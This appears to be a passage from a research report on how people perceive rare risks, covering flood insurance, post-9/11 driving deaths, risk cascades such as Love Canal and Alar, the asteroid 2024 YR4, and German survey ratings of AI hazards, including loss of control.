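Fading memory is a plausible cause, but the insurance on offer also got worse. Early estimates put insurers' losses from Northridge at about $2.5 billion, but the final figure was $12.5 billion, according to the National Academies. Because the law tied earthquake cover to home insurance, many companies tried to avoid offering earthquake cover by withdrawing home insurance. By 1995, companies with nearly 95% of the market had restricted homeowners' policies or stopped offering them, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *Northridge earthquake remembered*. The state created the Authority in 1996 to take over the risk. Ten years after the earthquake, an article on Consumer Watchdog's website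 described the cover as expensive, with fewer sellers and lower benefits than before.

Homeowners who dropped earthquake insurance in those years may have forgotten the danger, or they may have decided that the new policy was poor value. Statewide take-up figures cannot be used to tell which. There is some sign that the terms matter. In 2016 the Authority cut its rates and added new options, and it gained 29,000 policies in eight months, nearly twice as many as in all of the previous year, though this was an increase of only about 3% (Insurance Journal, 2016).

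Floods are a better test of fading memory because the federal program keeps selling insurance after a disaster. Wagner (2021) notes in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* that the program's premiums also barely changed in real terms during the 1990s and 2000s. A sudden change in the insurance on offer is therefore unlikely to explain why take-up falls in the years after a flood.

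### Flood insurance below cost

Katherine Wagner studied why so many people refuse flood insurance that seems a bargain. She linked flood policies, claims and house records for 20 states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2017. Fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones bought cover, although the average premium was only about two-thirds of their expected payouts, a discount of some $450 a year. Wagner estimated that only about half of these homeowners would pay as much as their expected payout, whereas standard theory predicts that all of them would pay more.

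One possible reason is that the uninsured know they are safer than their neighbours. A house on a slight rise might flood half as often as the one next door, and its owner would be right to refuse a policy priced for both. Wagner tested this with reforms that Congress passed in 2012 and 2014, which raised premiums for older houses but not for newer ones that had to meet rules on raised foundations. If people knew their own risk, the safest owners should have been the first to leave as prices rose, and the average claim among those who stayed should have gone up. Prices affected who bought, but Wagner found no detectable change in average claims. The test is imprecise because hurricanes make claims so erratic, but when she left out the areas that the most variable storms had struck, she could rule out an effect more than a quarter as large as the one needed to explain low take-up.

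Homeowners did respond to one visible sign of safety. When insurance was the same price, owners of houses subject to the foundation rules were about 25% less likely to have it, and their houses were 18% less likely to produce a claim. This suggests that homeowners gave some weight to the chance of a flood.

Whether the insurance looks like a bargain depends heavily on counting Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Without it, the average premium would have roughly equalled the average cost, so a homeowner who ignored floods of that size would have thought the price about fair. Wagner estimates that ignoring such floods could explain 45% of the gap between what people would pay and what the insurance was worth. But a risk-averse household should buy insurance even at a fair price.

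Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, disagree that the insurance is cheap, calculating that 97% of the policyholders in their sample paid more than their expected loss. Their sample differs a good deal from Wagner's because it excluded expensive homes and areas prone to storm surge, and ended in 2008. The two results may also be compatible if a minority of very exposed houses account for much of the cost. In Amornsiripanitch and colleagues' data, the premium was no higher than the expected damage for about 42% of the at-risk homes in high-risk zones. Flood insurance is therefore probably a bargain for many homeowners and an ordinary or poor deal for many others, which makes the "fewer than 60%" figure less surprising. This does not explain why 31% in those zones go without insurance even though the price is good.

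### What buyers choose

Collier and colleagues studied how people who buy flood insurance think about risk, using data on 103,080 households that had made a claim on their policy. Each household had chosen a deductible, the part of any loss it pays itself, and a coverage limit, the most the insurer will pay.

Under expected utility theory, a household whose premium exceeds its expected loss should leave part of the risk uninsured by choosing a high deductible and a limit below the full value of the house. Yet more than 94% of these households chose one of the two lowest deductibles, $500 or $1,000, although deductibles of up to $5,000 were available, and 77% insured their home for its full replacement cost.

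Economists usually try to fix such a mismatch by assuming that people are more risk-averse. People's choices of coverage limit implied a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2.7, which is unremarkable, but their choices of deductible implied 139. A person with $200,000 and a coefficient of 139 would refuse to bet $1,010 on a coin toss, however large the prize, and hardly anybody is that cautious. Even with a coefficient of 2.7, the theory predicted limits that were too low by an average of 34% of the replacement cost.

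A model in which people overweight small probabilities did much better, predicting limits only 2 points too high. In an earlier version of the work, *Risk Preference Inconsistencies across Low and High Stakes*, Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) estimated that households choosing a deductible acted as if a typical yearly claim rate of 1.4% were 22%. The overweighting was about half as strong when households chose a limit.

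Collier and colleagues' sample contained no one who had turned insurance down, so their result can be consistent with the evidence that people ignore floods. Suppose that 100 households each face a 1.4% yearly chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $1,400, and that full cover costs $2,000. Forty of them have a threshold of concern above 1.4%, so they treat the chance as zero and refuse. The other 60 treat it as 5%, think $2,000 is cheap, and buy. A researcher who studied only the insurer's files would find that everyone overweights the risk of a flood, while one who surveyed all 100 households would find that 40% disregard it. Laboratory bids for insurance against unlikely losses split similarly.

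Overweighting would appear among buyers even if no one had a threshold. If people's weights were scattered evenly around the true probability, those who gave it too much weight would still be the most likely to pay $2,000. The contracts are therefore weak evidence about homeowners in general. However, Collier and colleagues compared zones where mortgage rules require insurance with zones where buying is voluntary, and found very similar coverage limits relative to home value. If only people who overweight floods wanted full cover, those required to buy insurance should have chosen lower limits.

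Another possible explanation is that some buyers simply accepted the program's figure. The program gives applicants an estimate of what it would cost to replace their home, and the most common limit is exactly that amount. This would explain the high limits without any distortion of probability, but not the low deductibles, unless agents suggested those as well.

### Explanations that need no threshold

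Price, as well as a threshold of concern, could explain why people go without insurance. Wagner estimated a price elasticity of −0.25, which means that a 10% rise in premiums lowers take-up by about 2.5%, say from 60% to 58.5%. Most earlier estimates that the National Academies reviewed were closer to zero, often around −0.10. If Wagner's estimate is extended in a straight line to a premium of zero, take-up rises by only a quarter, from 60% to about 75%. This extrapolation is unreliable because it goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that price is not the main obstacle.

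Price still affects some decisions to buy flood insurance. In 2023 FEMA finished moving to premiums based on each property's own risk, and about 66% of premiums rose in the first year. A December 2025 study found that these increases substantially reduced take-up, with steep declines in lower-income communities, according to Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis*. But the number of federal policies had been falling since long before these increases, from a peak of 5.7 million in 2009 to 4.9 million by the end of 2021, as CSFI's *An Evaluation of Risk Rating 2.0 Impacts on National Flood Insurance Program* (2024) notes.

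Some households cannot afford the premium, whatever they think of the risk. In most neighbourhoods, the median premium is between 0.5% and 1.5% of the median household income, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Premiums Under the National Flood Insurance Program*. Wagner adds that incomes in high-risk zones are generally above average, and that many uninsured people can evidently afford cover, because they buy it after a flood. A tight budget is therefore a poor explanation for why the typical uninsured homeowner lacks cover, but a reasonable one for poorer households. The Congressional Budget Office's *Flood Insurance in Communities at Risk of Flooding* (2024) found higher take-up in richer communities and in those made up mostly of second homes. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found that in the poorest 30% of neighbourhoods, more than 90% of the homes that should have had full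 cover lacked it.

Federal disaster grants are much smaller than flood insurance payouts, although economists have long suspected that people go uninsured because they expect the government to help them. From 2016 to 2023 the average federal flood insurance payout was $57,410, while the average FEMA grant to a household was $3,014. Wagner calculated that such grants explain less than 15% of the gap between what homeowners will pay for insurance and what it is worth. In a survey she cites, homeowners expected federal aid to cover about 10% of their damage, which is roughly what they get, so they don't seem to overestimate it.

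It has been hard to establish whether disaster aid discourages people from buying insurance, because dangerous places get more of both. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (Robinson, Botzen and Zhou, 2021) describes two cases in which a positive relation between aid and insurance turned negative once researchers dealt with this kind of problem. In one, Carolyn Kousky and colleagues used presidents' apparent tendency to grant more disaster aid in politically important states around elections. That extra aid is unrelated to how flood-prone a place is, and it was followed by lower demand for insurance.

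In Robinson and colleagues' experiment with 200 students in Amsterdam, demand for flood insurance fell when compensation was certain or had known odds, but not when the odds were unknown. Real disaster aid is often closer to the last case. The National Academies cite several studies, including Kunreuther's 1978 survey, on whether people consider aid when deciding about insurance. Telling people about aid usually lowers what they will pay for insurance, but they may not think of it unprompted. Expected aid probably reduces demand a little, but the grants are too small for it to be the main cause of low demand.

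Policy and claims files can neither support nor rule out distrust of insurers as an explanation, because they do not record what homeowners think of the company. Fear that an insurer will go bankrupt should matter little for federal flood policies, because the government backs them, but a homeowner might still expect the insurer to dispute every claim.

Owners in high-risk zones must have flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage, so some people may be buying insurance they don't want. RAND's *Evaluating National Flood Insurance* found considerable compliance with this rule nationwide, though it varied from place to place, whereas Wagner describes the rule as unenforced and cites a calculation by Gallagher that 97% of policyholders buy by choice. When floods hit northern Vermont in 1998, only 16% of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had insurance, although 45% were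 legally required to have it. To the extent that lenders enforce the rule, take-up in high-risk zones overstates how many people are worried about floods.

The rule may also explain some of the early cancellations. People are most likely to buy flood insurance just after buying a house, when a lender is most likely to check, and they often let it lapse the following year. They may never have been worried about floods, in which case a lapse doesn't show that they have forgotten one. The same pattern is evidence against the idea that paperwork puts people off, since renewing takes only a payment.

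The explanation closest to a threshold is that people don't know they are in danger. FEMA's maps are often out of date, and GAO, the congressional watchdog, warns that they may lead homeowners to underestimate their risk. The maps can also make people think the danger stops at the edge of a high-risk zone, when about 40% of federal flood claims come from outside the zones. Surveys that Wagner cites found that 60% to 70% of coastal homeowners put their flood risk below the official estimate. Some of this is probably ignorance, because house prices fall when FEMA redraws a map, and fall much less where there has been a recent flood. Buyers and sellers seem to learn something from the new map that they would already have known after a flood.

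Homeowners may lack flood insurance because they don't know they live in a flood zone, or because they have seen the 1% probability on the map and dismissed it as below their threshold for concern. In one survey, about 40% of residents of high-risk zones said they were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade, which fits either explanation. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask each household what it believes the probability to be, give it the correct figure, and see whether it then buys insurance.

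## Public reactions to real disasters and to warnings of imagined ones

A flood leads more households in the area to buy flood insurance for a few years. Some disasters also change the behaviour of people far away. The most studied example is the change in how Americans travelled after 11 September 2001, when hijackers crashed four airliners and killed about 3,000 people.

### Driving instead of flying

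After the September 11 attacks, Americans flew 20% fewer passenger miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% fewer in December, according to *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006). Gigerenzer suspected that some people who avoided flying drove instead, and that some of them died on the road. Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

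To estimate the deaths, he took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. The first eight months of 2001 had about nine more fatal crashes a month than that average, so he added nine to each month's baseline. Fatal crashes exceeded this adjusted baseline in each of the 12 months from October 2001, by 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers he counted on the four planes.

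The excess averages 125 crashes a month, compared with a monthly total of 2,500 to 3,500. In the previous five years, the largest deviation from a given month's average was typically about 115. One month with such an excess would therefore mean little, but twelve in a row are harder to attribute to chance. A slow upward drift for some unrelated reason could also produce them.

Other researchers disputed both the size of the effect and its cause. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) recount the main exchange in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. Su and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that American driving normally grows by about 2.9% a year, almost exactly the growth that Gigerenzer had treated as unusual for late 2001. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where drink and drug citations also rose, and concluded that stress had made people drive worse.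 Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving per inhabitant had risen by 27 miles in late 2001, compared with the usual 10. Driving rose most in states with many highways or cars per person, and deaths rose most in the states where driving had risen most.

The state figures make it likelier that some people switched from flying to driving, but they describe states, not individual travellers. A critique of Gigerenzer's first article on the subject, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, had already objected that his design could not test his hypothesis. Totals can show that flying fell while driving and deaths rose, but not that the people who gave up flying were the ones who died. Fear was also not the only reason to avoid flying, since new security checks had made it slower.

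Stress probably caused some of the extra road deaths too. Discover magazine reported that road deaths in Israel were 69% higher three days after attacks that killed more than ten people, although people there were not switching from flying to driving. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. They estimated 344 extra deaths a month in late 2001, about as many as Gigerenzer's method gives for October, November and December combined, and attributed about 2,170 deaths to the attacks overall. Several hundred to about two thousand deaths seems a fair range.

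Similar attacks elsewhere had different results. After bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected from past trends and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads. Cyclists suffered 214 (15.4%) more casualties than expected in the second half of the year. Casualties had already been about 3% above the forecast before July, so a little of this excess may be unrelated to the bombs. Car casualties did not rise. Few people drive into central London, where parking is scarce and drivers pay to enter. Frightened travellers' choices seem to have depended a good deal on what other transport was available.

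These travel statistics can't establish probability neglect, because they don't record how likely people thought another attack was. Someone who stayed off planes may have ignored the odds, or may have believed that more hijackings were coming. That belief was not absurd, since a man tried to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after the September attacks, and four more bombers tried and failed in London two weeks after the July ones. Still, it would have taken a great many attacks to make driving the safer choice. If a short nonstop flight is about as risky as a long one, a 600-mile drive is as dangerous as 50 flights, so flying would have had to become 50 times as dangerous to match it.

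Lack of control, part of the dread dimension in the rating surveys, is a common explanation for the fear of flying. Gigerenzer doubts that it is enough, because car passengers have hardly any control either and are seldom afraid.

### How one accident comes to stand for a wider danger

The number of people killed in an accident is a poor guide to how strongly the public reacts. Slovic argued in a 1987 article in *Science* that an accident matters partly as a signal of how dangerous something is. A train wreck can kill dozens of people without changing anyone's view of trains, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor may frighten a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come. His example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and stronger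 opposition to nuclear power. In his surveys, accidents had the most signal value when the hazard scored high on both dread and unknown risk.

Reacting to a signal can be sensible. A safety engineer who learns that a supposedly impossible failure has occurred should raise their estimate of the probability of another, even if nobody was hurt.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues described how such a signal travels, a process they called "social amplification of risk". Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and neighbours each pass on some of what they hear, leave out the rest and add an interpretation. People then act on the version that reaches them. They stop buying a product, sell their houses or demand a law, and these reactions do further harm, which can extend to companies and places that had no part in the accident. The same process can also make a risk seem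 smaller. Radon in basements kills far more people than most hazards that make the news, but few people along the chain have a reason to repeat the warning. The framework is useful as a list of places to look, but it is hard to test as a theory because almost any outcome counts as either amplification or its opposite.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, define an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which each person who voices a belief makes it easier for others to bring to mind, and so more plausible to them. Some people repeat a warning because they know little and adopt what others seem to believe (an informational cascade). Others repeat it to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think (a reputational cascade).

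An informational cascade can go wrong even if everybody reasons well. Suppose that a site is safe and that each resident has a private clue, such as a smell or a child's rash, which points to the truth 70% of the time. The residents announce their opinions in turn. There is a 9% chance that the first two clues both wrongly point to danger. If they do, a third resident with a reassuring clue has two clues for danger and one for safety, and sensibly says "danger". The third resident would have said this whatever their own clue was, so the fourth learns nothing from it and is in the same position, as is everyone after. Including cases where the first few residents disagree before a pair agrees, the neighbourhood ends up wrong about 16% of the time. If the residents had pooled a hundred clues, they would almost never have been wrong.

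#### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding in early 1978 but said the levels were not threatening.

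Residents could not judge this themselves. The health department gave them blood-test figures without explaining them, so they relied on the local newspaper and one another. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door urging her neighbours to report every ailment, even a few extra pimples, which was bound to increase the number of reports. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and wanted pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. He presumably meant to be careful, but Gibbs asked what a dump that could hurt small children would do to everyone else.

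By then, anyone who questioned the health data risked being accused of taking part in a cover-up. The governor was running for re-election, and residents shouted at him that he was killing their children. The state agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 a study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and someone leaked it to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up similar sites. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

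Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has shown that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk, and they cite several official reviews that found no abnormal pattern of illness. Their conclusion now looks too confident, because in 2011 Austin and colleagues, who had followed former residents for New York State, reported more premature births than expected among children born there. The story is still a good illustration of how a belief spreads, but beliefs that spread this way can be partly right.

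#### Alar

The scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is the better case for studying probability, because people had figures to argue about. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer from it. The television programme *60 Minutes* ran the story in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The EPA estimated the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the environmental group's estimate. By the time the EPA announced the lower risk, schools had taken apples off their menus and demand had collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the US market.

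Parents had little to lose by ignoring the correction, so its failure may not be the probability neglect it looks like. They could easily buy other fruit, and a family that gives up apples for a month hardly needs to know whether the risk was one in 4,200 or one in 250,000.

Politicians have similar incentives when they spend public money. After TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, rumours of a bomb led to new airport security measures within months, although investigators had found no sign of one. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that governments neglect probability much as individuals do, because they answer to those individuals. Ayton and colleagues cite a cost-benefit analysis which estimated that the extra American spending on homeland security after 2001 cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved, compared with the $1 million to $10 million that regulators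 usually accept.

### Catastrophes that had not happened

Every cascade described so far began with a visible incident, such as a leaking dump or a plane crash. Warnings about events that have never occurred must attract attention without such an incident. In four well-documented cases they did, though the effects of that attention varied greatly.

#### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about families in and around Kansas City living through a nuclear war. Around 100 million people watched it. The film gave no probability of war, and experts disagreed too much in their estimates to provide one.

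William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found little change in opinions about nuclear policy. Opinions may have had little room to change, because nuclear war was already a leading political issue and hundreds of thousands of people had marched against the arms race in New York the year before. The film did affect Ronald Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles in 1987, but so much else had changed by then, above all in Moscow, that the film deserves little credit.

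#### The Day After Tomorrow

In the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down the Atlantic Ocean circulation and freezes the northern hemisphere within days. Climate scientists thought that speed impossible. In the main international climate assessment at the time, no model projected a complete shutdown of the circulation before 2100.

Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. National opinion had not visibly moved. About a tenth of adults had seen the film, and they were more worried about global warming than those who had not, although worried people may also have been more likely to see it. Thomas Lowe and colleagues avoided this selection problem by questioning British cinema-goers before and after the film. They came out more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events than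 they had before, perhaps because the plot was so far-fetched. Many also wanted to do something but did not know what.

This is the clearest evidence in any of the four cases that people can worry more about an event without thinking it more likely. If the film had worked only through the availability heuristic, it should have raised people's estimates of the probability as well as their concern.

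#### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Without repairs, some errors were practically certain, but nobody knew how bad they would be. Forecasts ranged from a few wrong invoices to failures of power grids and banks, and there was no agreed probability of a serious breakdown.

The Year 2000 computer problem drew growing attention for about three years. The United States appointed a presidential council and a special Senate committee, and most estimates put worldwide spending by governments and companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who expected major problems fell during 1999 as organizations announced that their repairs were done, which is consistent with people following the evidence. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and public interest ended within days.

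People still dispute whether the money was well spent. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Defenders reply that the late starters could copy repairs that others had paid for. The public never had to do anything, which may matter more for the question of attention. Specialists had a known remedy and a deadline, and managers feared lawsuits if the work was late.

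#### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Of the four, only the asteroid had a probability that astronomers calculated and published as it changed. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, and the first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). It was roughly 60 metres across, large enough to wreck a city.

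| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | 0.05% |
| Late January 2025 | over 1% |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% |
| 23 February 2025 | 0.005% |

The February figures are from NASA, as listed in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8%.

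The rise and collapse did not mean that anyone had made a mistake. Suppose that early observations place the asteroid somewhere along a line 100 Earths long, with Earth on it, so that the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.1%. Further observations shorten the line again, most likely leaving Earth off it. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern. If a 3.1% estimate is accurate, there should be no impact in about 97 of 100 such cases, which makes the next warning harder to issue.

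Attention to the asteroid 2024 YR4 followed its estimated chance of impact fairly closely. Once the chance passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official impact notice, on 29 January. Griffin reports in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* that press coverage increased with the odds, and that by February reporters regularly called the asteroid a city killer. At least 63 observatories and other instruments supplied more than 500 observations, and astronomers won time on the James Webb Space Telescope. All of this took about two months. Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that further Webb observations in February 2026 ruled out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

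News coverage is weak evidence of how many people were afraid, because it records what editors chose to print. Still, few of the readers were in danger. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia, so the asteroid could not have struck most of the places where the English-language press covered it.

In December 2004, the chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth reached 2.7%. Apophis was more than five times as wide as 2024 YR4, yet it seems to have received much less public attention, for reasons unrelated to its size or probability. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) notes that the alarm lasted only a few days, until astronomers found Apophis in older images. Those days coincided with the Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed over 200,000 people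 and filled the news.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that the rarest and largest disasters usually get too little attention. His title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn to stop doing that because they see the fish stocks shrink, but they have no such chance to learn from a catastrophe that happens once or has never happened. Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about the rarest catastrophes, the reverse of the familiar pattern with risks such as nuclear power.

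He gives three reasons. People have no example to call to mind, so the availability heuristic makes them less concerned. Very large numbers of victims numb people's feelings. And the threat of punishment does not deter anyone from causing a disaster so great that no court or company would survive it.

The evidence for numbing comes mostly from small experiments on helping. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked participants to judge a clean-water plan that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. Participants valued the plan more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In 2007 Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants $5 and a chance to donate some of it. Participants gave more than twice as much to a named, hungry girl as to millions of hungry people described in statistics. Maier and colleagues repeated this study with a much larger sample in 2023 and found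 no such difference, so at least the best-known result on numbing is now in doubt.

Numbing also seems to conflict with the rating surveys, in which people dreaded hazards that kill many at once. The two findings are compatible if people react much more strongly to a thousand deaths than to one, but hardly more strongly to a billion than to a million. The surveys do not test the second comparison, because none of the ordinary hazards they listed could kill a billion people.

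The four cases count against the simplest version of Wiener's argument. Neither a Y2K breakdown nor a nuclear war between superpowers had happened, yet both held public attention for years. But people did have related examples to draw on. Everyone knew about Hiroshima, and computers failed every day. A meteor about 20 metres wide had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring over 1,500 people, and Hollywood films had shown larger impacts. Remembering a smaller event of the same kind, or seeing a fictional one, may be enough to make people pay attention to a catastrophe that has never happened.

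The case of asteroid 2024 YR4 supports both sides of the debate over whether the public or experts worry more. In February 2025 the press was more excited than the astronomers. Yet the telescopes, the warning network and the rules for issuing notices existed only because specialists had asked for them for decades, with little pressure from voters. The public responded to a particular asteroid with a possible impact date, but left the general risk from asteroids, which is what Wiener has in mind, to the experts.

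Wiener also warns against overdoing precaution, because measures against one catastrophe can cause another. The road deaths after September 2001 are a small example of this.

### Which features win attention

These cases were all chosen because they became famous, which limits what we can learn from them. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge the same limitation in their own examples, which they chose because the data illustrated their argument well. For every warning that caught on, probably dozens with a vivid image and a clear villain have been forgotten. In 2012, for instance, the physicist Pete Riley estimated a 12% chance within a decade of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which could damage power grids across whole continents. That is about four times the asteroid's peak figure, and it seems to have troubled the public far less, though nobody measured the two reactions in the same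 way.

Asteroid warnings avoid the problem of choosing cases after the fact, because astronomers keep a complete list of them, including those that came to nothing. Two or three objects a year reach level 1 on the Torino scale, which grades impact threats from 0 to 10 by probability and size. One of them, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), was a hundred-metre asteroid whose chance of impact initially reached 1 in 8,300. Counting the news stories about each object would show how attention varies with the odds, the size and the date.

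The evidence for each candidate feature remains uneven until someone does that. The table draws on the experiments and insurance records as well as the cases.

| Feature | Evidence that it wins attention | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid image | Film-goers became more worried about climate change; a gruesome description of cancer had no significant overall effect on what students would pay | Moderate for worry soon afterwards, weak for anything lasting |
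| Precedent | More households insure after floods; travellers avoided planes and trains after attacks | Strong for recent events, though the year-2000 problem drew attention without one |
| Blameable agent | People reacted far more to nuclear waste than to equally risky radon; Love Canal and Alar each had a company to accuse | Moderate, because waste and radon differ in other ways too |
| Date and place | The year-2000 problem and 2024 YR4 had exact dates, but only a broad range of places | Weak, with two cases for a date and almost nothing for a place |
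| Personal exposure | Love Canal's residents led the campaign; much of the press coverage of 2024 YR4 appeared where it could not strike | Mixed: it helps to start a campaign but is not necessary |
| Available remedy | Managers paid for year-2000 repairs; British film-goers wanted to act on climate change but did not know how | Weak for attention, moderate for action |

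## Ratings of AI hazards and the features of takeover and capability-jump scenarios

Several surveys have asked people to rate AI hazards. Most questions are about AI in general or one thing it might do, but a few come close to describing a takeover or a capability jump.

### Artificial intelligence on the classic scales

The Basel Risk Norms include both "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear energy" among their 1,004 items, so in principle they allow a direct comparison of the two on all nine classic scales. But Hussain and colleagues analysed the list as a whole, and their article does not give AI's scores, which are in a separate data file. The article therefore does not show whether people dreaded AI more or less than nuclear energy or a familiar hazard such as cycling.

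The scores for AI would be hard to interpret anyway. The researchers finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, just before ChatGPT's public launch, when few people had used such a chatbot. Respondents saw only the words "artificial intelligence", and several of the scales ask about deaths. Someone who pictured a takeover could answer these more easily than someone who pictured software for sorting job applications. Only about 47 people rated each item on these scales, and an average would mix the two kinds of answer.

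According to Chapman University's *Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024), 46.8% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work. About as many feared air pollution, and fewer (36.4%) feared break-ins. These figures give only a rough idea of how fear of an AI takeover compares with fear of familiar dangers, because the AI question was about job loss.

### Seventy-one statements about AI

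The most detailed ratings come from Germany. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". Each of 1,100 members of the public rated a random 15 of them. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), the same team compared these ratings with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany.

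People rated how likely each development was, how risky it was to them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the six-point scales to scores from −100 to +100. A score of +20 is the mildest answer on the positive side, so a likelihood score of +20 means roughly "slightly more likely than not to happen", not a 20% probability. The table shows the statements closest to a takeover or a capability jump, with criminal misuse for comparison.

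| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Overall: public | Overall: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 | −46 | −51 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 | +39 | +23 | −43 | −78 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 | −43 | −81 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 | +49 | +16 | −22 | −4 |
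| can optimize itself | +45 | +58 | +43 | +30 | −10 | +29 |
| learns faster than humans | +61 | +42 | +35 | +9 | −4 | +16 |
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +91 | +68 | +78 | −66 | −92 |

On average, the public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI within ten years but that AI would not destroy humanity. The experts thought both outcomes unlikely. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their scores could easily be off by 20 points or more, but the gaps between the public and the experts on these two statements are too large for that error to explain.

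The public strongly disliked the idea of losing control of AI. It expected AI to learn faster than humans and to optimize itself, but felt close to neutral about both. The survey's statements about these two abilities come closest to describing a capability jump, though neither covers how fast AI as a whole would improve.

Other results from the same project suggest that people care a great deal about control. When Brauner and colleagues asked the public to choose the main priority for governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, and 13.0% chose transparency, the next most popular option. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) is the journal version of the team's comparison of the public with experts. PsyPost reports that its ratings fell into two clusters, one of supportive systems, such as health monitors, and one of autonomous systems that make political decisions or determine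 warfare. The public was quicker than the experts to treat the autonomous systems as a severe threat.

### Likelihood and overall evaluation

Perceived benefits and risks together explained 96.4% of the variance in the public's average overall evaluations of the 71 statements. In a regression with both, a statement rated one standard deviation higher in benefit was 0.71 standard deviations higher in overall evaluation, and one rated a standard deviation higher in risk was 0.50 lower. Expected likelihood was not significantly correlated with overall evaluation (0.05).

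People seem to have judged each development by how good or bad it would be, whether or not they expected it. This resembles probability neglect, but respondents who reasoned perfectly would also have left likelihood out of their answers, because the researchers asked how positive or negative each development would be "should it come true". In expected utility theory, that is a question about utility alone. A house fire is just as bad for someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of one as for someone with a 1-in-10 chance.

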